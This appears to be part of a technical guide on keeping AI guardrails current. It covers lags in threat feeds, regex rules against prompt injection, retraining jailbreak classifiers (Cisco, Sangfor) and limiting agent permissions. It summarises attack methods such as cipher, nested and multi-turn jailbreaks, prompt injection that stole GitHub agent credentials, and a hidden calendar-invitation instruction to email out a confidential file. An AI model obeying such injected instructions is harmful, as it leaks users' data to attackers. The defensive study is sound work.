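Emeksiz and colleagues studied which public sources cover real attacks without also flagging everything else. They took 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024 and 12 comparison cases, mostly serious vulnerabilities, for which they found no public report of harm. Research published by leading security vendors covered 42 of the attacks and 4 of the comparison cases. US government alerts covered only 15 attacks but none of the comparison cases. The National Vulnerability Database covered 11 of the 54 attacks and 11 of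 the 12 comparison cases, so it is useful for deciding what to patch but gives poor warning of attacks. Two kinds of source together covered 92.6% of the attacks.

Two sources can cover nearly every attack even though feeds hardly overlap, because the studies count different things. Emeksiz and colleagues count an attack as covered if there is one relevant report, even if it comes afterward. The overlap studies count every address and file separately. A feed can mention nearly every campaign and still list few of the addresses that a firewall needs. The 92.6% figure also overstates coverage because the study left out attacks that no public source had given any sign of by the day they happened.

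The study's precision figures have the base-rate problem described earlier. Vendor research has a precision of 91.3%, but the sample contains more than four attacks for every comparison case. If there were ten harmless vulnerabilities for every attack, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 19%.

Social media can report threats before feeds do, though less often than the headline numbers suggest. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system of LLM agents that monitored X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord for 31 days in March and April 2026 and turned 873,973 posts into 8,288 threat reports. Each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. Two security engineers checked 1,000 of the reports to see whether the system had simply collected bad data. They rejected 1.8% of the reports that had no match in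 the feeds and 2.2% of those that had one, so the unmatched reports were about as reliable as the rest.

The evidence for early warning is weaker. When the system and a feed both had an indicator, the system had it first in only 18.7% of cases. Its average lead of 72 hours over PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, covers only the 71 of 227 cases in which the system was ahead. Social media is therefore more useful as a supplement to a feed than as a replacement. One of the system's reports concerned attacks on a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, in which intruders stole keys to AI services. The report came 1.9 days before the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, but attackers had started using the flaw only 20 hours after it was disclosed.

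All of these studies measure conventional indicators, namely domains, addresses, file fingerprints and vulnerability listings. Even the Langflow case involved an ordinary software flaw. A company can't use these figures to work out how late PromptIntel is or how many prompt injections it misses. A study of that would need a dated list of attacks on AI systems from sources other than the feed, an archive of the feed's entries, and a way to match the two by technique rather than by exact text. It would also need some harmless techniques, to check that the feed doesn't report everything.

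The agent incidents that Manifold Security reviewed took a median of 70 days to be disclosed. Attacks by outsiders may come to light sooner, but if 70 days were typical, the 46 hours that automation can save in the earlier example would be less than 3% of the total lag.

### Flaws that never get a public identifier

Some attacks are missing from every feed because the companies that know about them don't publish a notice. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), published in The Register in April 2026, describes attacks on three AI agents that work inside the code-hosting service GitHub. The researcher Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University used prompt injection to hijack the agents, made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and steal access keys. All three companies paid bug bounties. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties,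 then kept quiet* reports payments of $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and an undisclosed sum from Google.

None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security software uses to recognise a known flaw. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were still "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning their systems were set to keep using an older release. A scanner that looks up CVEs would not flag that release, and a feed built on CVEs would have no entry for it. The subscriber would have no way to tell that the clean result reflected a gap in the data.

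AI companies sometimes describe such flaws as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk", according to a follow-up article that ThreatCluster reposted. This is partly fair, because a CVE usually tells users to install a fix and nobody can remove prompt injection from a model completely. But users who were warned could still have updated the agent or removed its access to the keys. The article also reports that Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4, which suggests the company considered it serious.

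Comparing feeds can't reveal this kind of gap, because the flaw is missing from all of them. A defender can narrow it by also collecting from vendors' release notes, changes to their security documentation and researchers' own websites. It also helps to update agents promptly even when the release notes don't mention security.

### Variants that a rule misses

A feed can also report an attack accurately but supply a rule that misses most versions of it. Agent Threat Rules is a good example because the project publishes both its failures and its successes.

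Each rule is a text file with labelled fields for an identifier, a severity, the kind of material to inspect (such as a message or a tool call), one or more patterns to look for, and references to public catalogues of attacks. The file also contains test cases, some that must trigger the rule and some that must not. The project's sample rule looks for a stock phrase that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Its harmless test case is a user asking the model to ignore a typo. A rule can enter the collection as experimental with one test case of each kind and needs at least five of each to count as stable.

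The patterns are regular expressions, which match sequences of characters with specified variations. They are fast and easy to inspect, but they don't take meaning into account. Agent Threat Rules acknowledges that the project's Python software also can't detect an attack spread over several messages.

When the collection had 61 rules, it caught 39.9% of the attacks in PINT, an outside test set of 850 samples, with 99.4% precision. Agent Threat Rules later reported 97.1% recall for a version with 419 rules, and the package page now gives 98.0%. These later figures come from a different test, a set of jailbreaks shared online and taken from NVIDIA's garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses by attacking them. They therefore don't show that the extra rules more than doubled recall.

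Recall rose much more slowly on PINT itself. Agent Threat Rules' *Research* reported 61.2% recall in April 2026, when the collection had about 100 rules. By late May, it had more than 400 rules and recall was 63.2%. The first 40 or so extra rules had added about 21 percentage points, and the next 300 added two.

The package page gives results for many test sets, all measured on 23 May 2026:

| Test set | Samples | Recall |
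|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks shared online | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | 63.2% |
| garak, all attack families | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.5% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

The jailbreaks shared online are the easiest test for these rules, because people copy them with few changes. The rule writers had probably seen them too, since the rule list includes attack families under names that garak uses, such as DanInTheWild. PromptInject contains reworded attacks, which regular expressions can't match unless someone anticipated the wording. HarmBench consists of harmful requests in plain language, and the project reasonably says its rules aren't meant to catch those. Adam Lin, who maintains the project, told Help Net Security (*Agent Threat Rules*) that every rule in the lowest-scoring tests had passed its own test cases. Those cases check only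 whether a rule does what its author intended, not how many attacks the author failed to think of.

The rules caught 99.1% of 4,957 conversations in which people tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave. Under the project's explanation, recall should have been low, because many of those attempts are also harmful requests in plain language. Perhaps a rule matched the layout of the transcripts. Before relying on a surprisingly good score, a defender should check which rules fired and on what text.

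Several of the sets contain only attacks, so false positives are impossible and 100% precision on them is meaningless. The project also scanned 96,096 real agent skills from public registries, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Its rules flagged 1.35% of these, and the project confirmed 57.7% of the flagged skills as malware. Some of the others may also be malicious, but 57.7% is far below the rules' 97% precision on a labelled set of 498 skills.

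The best test set for a company resembles the attacks it faces. If 90% of those attacks are copied jailbreaks and 10% are rewordings like those in PromptInject, the rules would catch about 88% of them. If the proportions were reversed, the rules would catch about 10%. A company whose assistant reads email needs samples with instructions hidden in email, in the languages its staff and suppliers use, along with plenty of ordinary messages. The attacks should also be newer than the rules, so that nobody could have written a rule after seeing them.

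A list of covered techniques can't replace such a test. Agent Threat Rules maps its rules to 78 of the 85 techniques in one public catalogue, or 91.8%. This means at least one rule addresses each of those 78 techniques, but it doesn't measure how many variants of each technique the rules catch.

### How quickly a detector decays

Classifiers handle rewording better, but they also get worse as attacks change. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate requests dated from February to December 2023. The legitimate requests came from real users of a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

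The other 3,000 are simulated. The authors took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on which ones worked, and drew ten a day. Half of the draws favoured templates with the most votes, because the authors assumed that novices use whatever is well known. The other half favoured templates that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. The authors then added a different harmful request to each drawn template.

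The researchers trained a classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained the classifier every week on all the data so far. In one version, people labelled every new request as jailbreak or legitimate, while in the other the previous week's classifier did so, which took no human labour. The table compares the results with each classifier set to flag 0.1% of legitimate requests.

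| Classifier | Recall, whole period | Recall, last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% | not given separately |

In the last month, retraining the classifier on its own labels cut the misses from 55 in 1,000 jailbreaks to 3. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the previous week's classifier could still label nearly all of the new attacks correctly.

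The method is sensitive to the labelled data a team starts with. With only one week of human-labelled data at the start, weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels reached 97.5% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 98.0% for a classifier that was never retrained and 99.8% for retraining on human labels. Retraining on only the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about, to save computing time, lowered recall to 97.8%, also slightly worse than no retraining. A team that wants to automate retraining should therefore start with good labels and keep a fixed classifier running for comparison.

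Retraining didn't prepare the classifier for a new kind of attack. Two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, produce text unlike anything in the data. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer from the model, the retrained classifier caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. Training the classifier on its own labels would teach it that the attacks it missed were legitimate. A feed is most valuable for attacks like these, because it can supply examples that the company's own system would have mislabelled.

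These results probably understate how fast a real detector decays. The 3,000 samples come from 76 templates, so much of the change over time is old templates gaining or losing popularity. The results also depend on the assumption that attackers don't adapt to the detector, though real attackers would try to. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks from 2023, so its decay rate shouldn't be used to set a retraining schedule for a system that reads email.

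### How a team can measure its own lag and coverage

To measure lag, a team that writes blocking rules needs a log of dates. Di Tizio and colleagues recorded five for each software flaw: when someone reserved an identifier, when the flaw became public, when someone first saw attackers use it, when the vendor released an update, and when a company installed it. The team can keep a similar log of the eight events from the start of this section. Software can automatically record the dates from collection onward, and the report usually gives its publication date.

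The time of an attack's first use is hard to establish, but the team can estimate it by running each new rule on stored logs from before the rule existed. The earliest genuine match shows that the attack had reached the company by that date, though it may have begun earlier elsewhere. The team can also count the genuine matches to see how many attacks arrived while the company had no rule, since a 60-hour lag with no matches does less harm than a 10-hour lag with 40.

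The team should report the median lag and the slowest cases, and keep unfinished cases in the count. Suppose ten reports each required a new rule, and the team released eight of the rules within two days but still hasn't released the other two after three weeks. An average of the finished cases would make the team look quick because it would leave out the two slowest.

To measure a feed's coverage, the team needs a list of attacks it learned about from other sources, such as its own incidents, vendors' notices and researchers' talks. For example, if the feed listed 12 of 30 such attacks before the team learned of them elsewhere, and added 6 more later, it covered 40% in time to help and 60% eventually. The team should record both figures, because a feed that is good for research may be too slow for blocking.

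To test the rules themselves, someone who hasn't read them should write variants of recent attacks and run them against an isolated copy of the system. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the rules catch 18 of 20 variants, their true recall could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%, provided the variants really differ from one another.

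Finding misses in live traffic takes more work. In the example from the first section, the rule let through 933 requests, of which two were attacks, so a reviewer sampling at random would read hundreds of messages for each miss. Starting from the effects is more efficient. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that looks only at requests that the model answered harmfully. It replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. This caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, far more than the retrained classifier did. For an email assistant, the team could start from tool calls that the guardrail blocked and trace each one back to the message that prompted it.

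The team should repeat the recall test every month on two sets of attacks, one that never changes and one that contains only attacks from the past month. If recall falls on the fixed set, a recent change has probably broken a rule. If recall holds steady on the fixed set but falls on the new one, the attacks have changed and the rules need new examples.

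## Turning a report into a detection rule or a retrained classifier

A defender who has fresh examples of an attack can write a signature or retrain a classifier. Cisco does both in the production system that Swanda and colleagues described in 2025, using signatures as a stopgap while it prepares the next version of its classifier.

### How Cisco decides which reports to read

The software behind Cisco's nightly collection gathers research papers, security blogs, vulnerability notices and vendors' threat reports, and analysts can add other sources by hand. To decide what deserves an analyst's time, the software scores each item against a list of priorities that Cisco reviews regularly. The list covers AI models, applications and attack techniques. A leading model ranks high because attackers gain more from breaking it, and indirect prompt injection ranks high because attackers use it often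 and it can do serious harm. The score is a weighted average:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

- T is the average priority of the attack techniques in the report.
- M is the average priority of the models or applications that the attack affects.
- S is the credibility of the source. Preprints score low because nobody has peer-reviewed them and some of their attacks are theoretical.
- E is ease of implementation. It combines how easily and how probably attackers would use the technique, whether a signature could detect it, and whether data or code for training a classifier already exists.

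The weights add up to 3, so dividing by 3 keeps P on the same 0-to-5 scale as its terms. Suppose a report describes a top-priority technique (T = 5) against an important model (M = 4), comes from a moderately credible source (S = 3) and scores well on ease (E = 4). Then P = (5 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 4.0. If the same attack appeared in a preprint with S = 1, the score would fall to 3.3. Items above a threshold, which Cisco does not disclose, go to an analyst, and the rest go into an archive.

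The formula can rank a report of an entirely new technique below a routine report about a familiar attack. Any technique missing from Cisco's list gets the lowest priority score, and with T = 0 the example would score only 2.3. Analysts can correct this by adding the item themselves or by giving the technique a temporary priority for 30, 60 or 90 days, but someone has to notice it first. A team that copies the formula should send unlisted techniques to a separate queue.

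The ease term rises both when an attack is easy to carry out and when a signature for it is easy to write. P is therefore a reasonable way to order analysts' work, since easy fixes are worth making early, but a poor measure of danger.

In 2026, Anthropic drafted a scale meant to measure the danger of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. They add the scores and may then raise the total but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have, the scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational. Under Cisco's averaging method, high scores on other factors could hide a zero like this.

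A score also needs a date, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software, would have been severe in December 2021, when nothing else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

### From the analyst's queue to a signature

When an analyst opens a high-scoring item, an LLM drafts a report that explains the attack, gives the success rate its discoverers claim, and suggests whether a signature would work. The analyst checks the draft against the original source, looks for harmless requests that a rule might also catch, and finds out whether an existing rule already covers the attack.

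A person then writes the signature in YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to identify malicious files. A YARA rule lists pieces of text, sequences of bytes or regular expressions and, like a NOVA rule, ends with a condition that combines them. A rule for the invoice email in Barracuda's report could match only emails that contain both text styled to be invisible and an order to include a task in a summary. A newsletter with a hidden preview line would meet only the first requirement, so the rule would not flag it. The rule would also miss an attack that phrased the order differently.

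YARA suits attacks that follow a template, and it always gives the same result for the same input. Cisco's software runs each new signature over all the prompts in its database, and the team inspects every difference from the previous set of rules. Retraining a classifier can change its verdict on any input, including inputs unrelated to the new attack, so Swanda and colleagues allow several days to weeks to validate a new model. Signatures can also correct a classifier's repeated mistakes, such as blocking a harmless kind of request.

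To retrain a classifier, Cisco's analysts add each new technique to a program that applies it to a stock of harmful requests. The program produces both single prompts and whole conversations, so the team doesn't have to wait for real attackers to supply enough samples.

The harmless examples need more care, because a few wrong labels can ruin a test. Suppose a team wants a classifier to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless requests. The team tests it on 10,000 requests labeled harmless, but 100 of them are actually attacks. A perfect classifier would flag those 100 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the limit. To check its labels, Cisco compares those from several LLMs, signature matches and the original sources. It sends the cases that matter most to human reviewers, such as detections in real customer traffic and borderline scores.

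People at Cisco still set the priorities, correct the draft reports, write the signatures, label the hard cases and review a new model's results before release. Swanda and colleagues give no figures for detection or for the time it takes to turn a report into a signature, so their paper is more useful as a guide to organising the work than as evidence of how well it performs.

Other large providers also work at two speeds. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes "point fixes", such as a regular expression that removes a known attack, which Google can deploy faster than a retrained model. To retrain a model, Google reproduces each reported attack, generates variants, and keeps some of them out of training to test the new model. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can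 often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but responding to attacks that expose a fundamental weakness takes weeks to months. Anthropic considers the effect on legitimate users when it chooses between these responses.

### Many examples from one attack

A classifier usually needs many examples of an attack, and a new report may contain only one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to generate the rest automatically, called jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. The defender then trains the classifier on these prompts along with the original.

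Peng and colleagues tried this on six attack strategies:

- refining a prompt repeatedly with another model's help
- nesting a request inside a writing or coding task
- persuading the model to attach a warning to an answer it should refuse
- filling the prompt with examples of bad behaviour
- escalating gradually over several messages
- writing the request in a cipher

The researchers also made a variant of each strategy, for example by changing the cipher, and kept it out of training. They aimed the attacks at three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind a classifier that checked inputs. They then compared five ways of using the examples.

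| Method | What it does with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the existing input classifier further | Best on the original strategies and on variants, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Regular expressions | Has an LLM write a pattern for each example | Strong on the original strategies, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also lost much of its effect on variants |
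| Similar examples | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks | Lost less on variants than the regular expressions did |
| Defensive reminder | Adds a sentence to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles | Sometimes did better on variants than on the original strategies |

Given one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. If both had worked half the time before, the original strategies would now work 0.2% of the time and the variants 3.2%, or 16 times as often.

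The copies accounted for much of the gain. With one observed example per strategy and no copies, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the fine-tuned classifier, averaged over originals and variants. With 1,000 attempts to generate copies per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the copies helped less, and the benefit was inconsistent.

The regular expressions also cut the success rate of the original attack strategies more than 15-fold after one example. The LLM had up to five tries at each pattern, and software rejected any pattern that missed its attack or matched a known harmless prompt. But the finished filter blocks a request if any pattern matches, so false positives add up. If 5,000 patterns each wrongly matched one in 100,000 harmless requests, with no overlap, together they would block 5% of harmless requests. Automatic rule writing therefore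 needs a limit on the whole collection's false positives as well as a test for each new rule.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, but they measured them on real ChatGPT queries from which the collectors had removed inappropriate content. That filter would have removed many harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a crime novelist's questions about poison. These are the requests a new rule is most likely to block, so users would probably see more refusals of harmless prompts than the test showed.

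The copies can also cause false positives. In one case, the generator was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb made from household items, but it wrote a request for a community warning signal made from household materials. A defender who labels that prompt as an attack trains the classifier to block emergency planning. A person, or at least another program, has to check that each copy still asks for something harmful.

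Rapid response also can't begin until an attack has succeeded and someone has noticed it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do great damage. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the defender can block the attack before the attacker has finished.

### What starts an update at Sangfor

Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, has automated most of the work needed to retrain a classifier once an attack is spotted. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been the main way of updating the company's commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, labels each request or exchange as harmful or harmless, assigns a category and gives a reason.

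An update starts with either a new jailbreak technique or a harmful topic that the guardrail was never trained to recognize. A new jailbreak technique puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form. Sangfor's security team collects these techniques from customers, its own attack exercises, recent papers and online forums, then writes a description of each and supplies at least 30 examples. Requests on an unfamiliar topic are phrased in ordinary language, and customers report most of them. A bank, for instance, might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling.

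The system also searches live traffic for unfamiliar topics. It converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

s = average of (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If a conversation's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours is 0.7, its score is 0.3. Sangfor scores the training examples against each other in the same way and flags conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the results. Even if live traffic matched the training data exactly, about 1% of it would exceed this threshold, or 1,000 conversations out of 100,000. The system therefore groups similar conversations and shows people only groups of 30 or more. This keeps the review manageable, but a serious harm that appears a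 dozen times will reach the team only if somebody reports it.

In tests for *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the guardrail LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% under three disguises that weren't in its training data. The AdaptiveGuard system retrains when it detects unfamiliar inputs. When Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's new threats, it never flagged dangerous safety advice or false claims about which country a territory belongs to as unfamiliar, because both read like ordinary sentences.

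A person confirms every trigger before anything else happens. The confirmation includes a written boundary between harmful and harmless. The boundary for gambling counts coaching someone to bet, helping them cheat or encouraging them to play as harmful, but not studying gambling, regulating it or warning against it. The later programs all work from this text, so a careless boundary would spoil the whole update.

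### Why each attack needs a harmless counterpart

Sangfor's next program generates about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, it works out how the technique changes the form of a request and applies the same change to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. For example, a harmful role-play prompt can ask for an advertisement for an illegal drug, while a harmless one can ask the model to speak as a Roman fire chief directing an evacuation. If all the role-play examples in training were harmful, the classifier could label every training example correctly by blocking all role-play, and it would then block harmless requests like the fire chief prompt too.

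For a new topic, every harmless example comes from close to the boundary. A request for a betting system is paired with a question about how banks detect illicit payments, which shares much of its vocabulary. Harmless examples about cooking or travel would not help, because the classifier could separate them from gambling by subject alone. Anthropic also uses synthetic harmful and harmless examples to train classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

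A second program checks the batch, rejecting badly formatted examples and testing each label against the written boundary. For a jailbreak technique, the batch must also include examples from all ten of Sangfor's harm categories, and 20% to 30% of its harmless examples must be close to the boundary. Rejected examples go back for repair.

Role-play also showed the greatest benefit. Before the updates, the guardrail wrongly flagged 430 of the 643 harmless role-play cases in Sangfor's test (66.87%). After the role-play update, it flagged 11 (1.71%). Recall rose only slightly, from 97.38% to 97.70%, so nearly all of the improvement went to users whom the guardrail would have blocked by mistake.

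Ming and colleagues built the test partly from harmless requests that the deployed guardrail had wrongly flagged, and added boundary cases that the security team wrote, so neither figure is a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. Testing a model on its own past mistakes makes it look worse than it usually is. The result does show that retraining removed a specific kind of over-blocking, which a test on random traffic could not easily have shown.

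A company with an email assistant can apply the same principle. If an attack email tells the assistant to forward a file, it should be paired with an ordinary email in which a colleague asks the recipient to forward one. The two texts may be nearly identical, so each training example must also record where the text came from and whether the user asked the assistant to act on it.

### Training on the classifier's own mistakes

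Sangfor trains on only part of the batch. To select it, the deployed guardrail judges every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps all the hard examples, then adds half as many easy ones on the side the guardrail handles better and a quarter as many on the side it handles worse.

In the gambling update, for example, the guardrail had been missing harmful requests. Based on the totals that Ming and colleagues report, the training set had about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The system added easy examples equal to 25% of the hard harmful count (380) and 50% of the hard harmless count (280), for a total of 2,740. Without any easy examples, the new classifier wrongly flagged 8.77% of harmless test cases. With the two percentages swapped, it flagged 8.02%.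 Sangfor's unswapped mix reduced this to 1.50%.

But training on all 4,000 examples worked nearly as well for gambling, with 2.01% wrongly flagged, and slightly better for role-play, with 1.40% against 1.71%. Rebalancing mainly saves computing time, which matters to Sangfor because each update retrains the model from its original base on everything kept so far. A team that updates its classifier only a few times a year can train on the full, evenly split batch and avoid the risk of rebalancing in the wrong direction.

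Starting from the base each time also lets Sangfor discard a failed update and return to the previous version, without its training affecting the next update.

### When the new classifier is good enough

A third program decides what to do with the retrained classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rule in the first section's example, with 90% recall and 27% precision, has an F1 of about 41%. Sangfor applies these thresholds:

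- Below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data and starts again.
- At 95 or above, with no loss of more than 5 points on any earlier threat, the classifier is ready to deploy.
- Anything else gets an extra round of training, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms.

After two failures, the system hands the problem to people.

These thresholds protect against missed attacks better than against over-blocking. The role-play test contains 1,260 harmful cases and 643 harmless ones. A classifier that caught every attack could wrongly flag 132 of the harmless cases, about one in five, and still reach an F1 of 95. The old guardrail had an F1 of 84 while blocking two-thirds of the harmless cases. Sangfor's results were far better than its thresholds required, but a team that copies the design should set a separate limit on false positives and measure them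 on ordinary traffic.

### How fast and how well Sangfor's system works

An update takes about 16 hours. People spend two hours confirming the trigger and preparing the evidence, generation takes five, checking and rebalancing take three, and training takes six on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The extra round of training, which two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues report in detail needed, adds about eight hours. The same job took Sangfor 40 to 90 hours by hand. Ming and colleagues put the new time at roughly a fifth of the old one, but their ranges allow for 18% to 60%.

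The 16 to 24 hours cover only part of the lag described in the previous section, because they start when somebody confirms the threat and exclude the release review. The larger gain may be in the number of threats handled. Sangfor's team used to handle three or four new threats a month. Between April and June 2026 it faced 15, and the system closed 14 of them on its own. The security team took over the other after the system failed on it twice. That attack was written in a language with little training data, and the LLMs that generate the system's examples are weak in such languages.

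Scores on older threats and on six public safety benchmarks held up as new threats were added. Ming and colleagues also repeated the six updates on three other base models and found similar results, so the method doesn't depend on Sangfor's particular guardrail. They released their test sets, which lets others check part of the work.

Still, the developer ran the evaluation itself. The authors include Sangfor staff, they chose which six threats to report in detail, and the main tests use Sangfor's traffic. They also tested on outside material by reproducing three published attacks, and the final classifier reached F1 scores between 92 and 97. Those test sets contain no harmless cases, so precision is automatically 100% and the scores correspond to recall of only 86% to 94%. The harm categories also follow local content rules, with entries such as damage to the nation's reputation, so a block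 that is correct by Sangfor's standard could be over-blocking elsewhere.

The guardrail handles only a single request or a single exchange, so attacks that build up over several messages are outside its scope. The tests also don't cover instructions hidden in documents that an assistant retrieves. The 14 closed threats are therefore weak evidence about prompt injection against an email assistant.

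Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each trigger, even though this slows the system down, because it makes the training data harder to poison. The precaution is justified because *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that a small share of poisoned reports can make an automatically retrained classifier block harmless requests.

### Choosing between a signature and a classifier

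A signature works better when an attack has distinctive, stable wording and the defender needs a rule immediately. Retraining takes longer but works better when attackers keep rewording the attack, or when harmful and harmless requests use the same words and differ only in purpose. If the attack is urgent and likely to change, the defender can release a narrow signature first and remove it once a retrained classifier catches the same samples.

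Lowering the score at which the existing classifier blocks requests is also quick. Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" of this kind for its Claude Fable 5 model and accepted that it would block more harmless requests. A lower threshold can block people's requests near the boundary even if they don't resemble the new attack, so a narrow signature is usually the fairer emergency measure. For an agent, restricting its permissions may be more effective than either kind of detector, as the next section explains.

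| | Signature | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can be ready the same day | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor before release review, often 1 to 10 days at Anthropic, days to weeks at Cisco |
| Examples needed | One, if its wording is distinctive | One plus generated copies, or at least 30 at Sangfor, with harmless counterparts |
| Reach to variants | Only the variations its author allowed for | Much wider, though weaker on variants than on the original attack |
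| Predictability | The same input always gets the same result, and a scan of stored prompts lists every change | Verdicts can change on unrelated requests |
| Typical cause of over-blocking | A pattern that also occurs in ordinary text | Training data in which a form or topic appears only in attacks |
| Best suited to | Copied templates and urgent gaps | Reworded attacks and harms that depend on meaning |

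## Restricting what an agent may do when an attack is reported

Suppose a feed reports that attackers are hiding instructions in calendar invitations. An employee asks the company's assistant about next week's meetings, and the assistant reads a stranger's invitation containing a hidden instruction to email a confidential file to an outside address. The company has no signature for the attack yet, and a retrained classifier may be days away. Meanwhile, the company can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant may do after it reads an invitation.

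Like other rules on tool calls, such a restriction works however the attacker phrases the instruction. But it also affects everyone who uses the restricted function, and nearly all of their invitations are harmless. The company therefore has to decide how severe the restriction should be and under what conditions to lift it.

### Seven responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Effect on the invitation attack | Who bears the cost | End it when |
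|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None, but the company learns whether the attack has arrived | Nobody | The review date passes without a match |
| Add a warning | Some employees may distrust an odd summary | Everyone who sees the warning | The guardrail strips hidden text from invitations |
| Require approval | A person sees the message before it leaves | Employees who send messages after reading invitations | A tested rule catches the reported samples and new variants |
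| Make a tool read-only | The assistant can read email but not send it | Employees who send email through the assistant | The attack fails on an isolated copy with sending switched on |
| Cut off a data source or domain | Invitations never reach the model, or data can't reach the attacker's site | Everyone who needs that source or site | The guardrail can clean the source, or the site's owner has removed the threat |
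| Disable the tool | The assistant can't use the calendar, or can't use email | Everyone who uses that tool | The vendor's fix passes the company's own test |
| Suspend the agent | The assistant does nothing at all | All users | The company knows what happened and has replaced any exposed passwords and keys |

The order is only approximate. Cutting off one obscure domain may inconvenience nobody, while a read-only mailbox stops a lot of work.

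A warning can go to the employee or the model, but warning the model achieves little. In a test by Shi and colleagues, described below, one defence told the agent to ignore every command except the user's task. This and two similar defences did little to reduce successful attacks.

Read-only access can also make a company feel safer than it is. It stops the assistant from deleting files or changing a supplier's details, but the assistant can still read a confidential file and send it out through another tool. A web browsing tool is only partly read-only, because each page request can carry data to an outside server. The company should check every way data can leave before it relies on read-only access.

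Suspension makes sense when the logs show that the assistant has already obeyed an attacker. A report about somebody else's assistant rarely justifies it.

### How a feed entry enters an access decision

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes a general design for access decisions that take threat reports into account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as SP 800-207. Under zero trust, a company evaluates each request on current evidence and gives no special treatment to requests from inside its own network.

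The design has three main components. A policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. A policy administrator carries out the decision, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection to the resource. In the company's case, the guardrail that checks tool calls would be the enforcement point. The engine bases its decision on who is asking, the state of their device, past behaviour, the resource's requirements and threat intelligence.

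The engine can combine these inputs using fixed criteria or a score. If it uses fixed criteria, a request must meet all of them, so when one criterion is "no active report against this data source", a single active report in the feed blocks the request. If it uses a score, each input contributes points, and a request that scores too low may get reduced access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

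In an invented example, a request earns up to 40 points for identity, 30 for normal behaviour and 30 for the absence of relevant threats. Full use of a mailbox requires 80 points and reading alone requires 50. The assistant usually scores 40 + 25 + 30 = 95. The report on invitations cuts the last 30 points to 10, so the total falls to 75 and the assistant can read email but not send it. Even if the feed cut them to zero, the assistant would have 65 points and could still read email.

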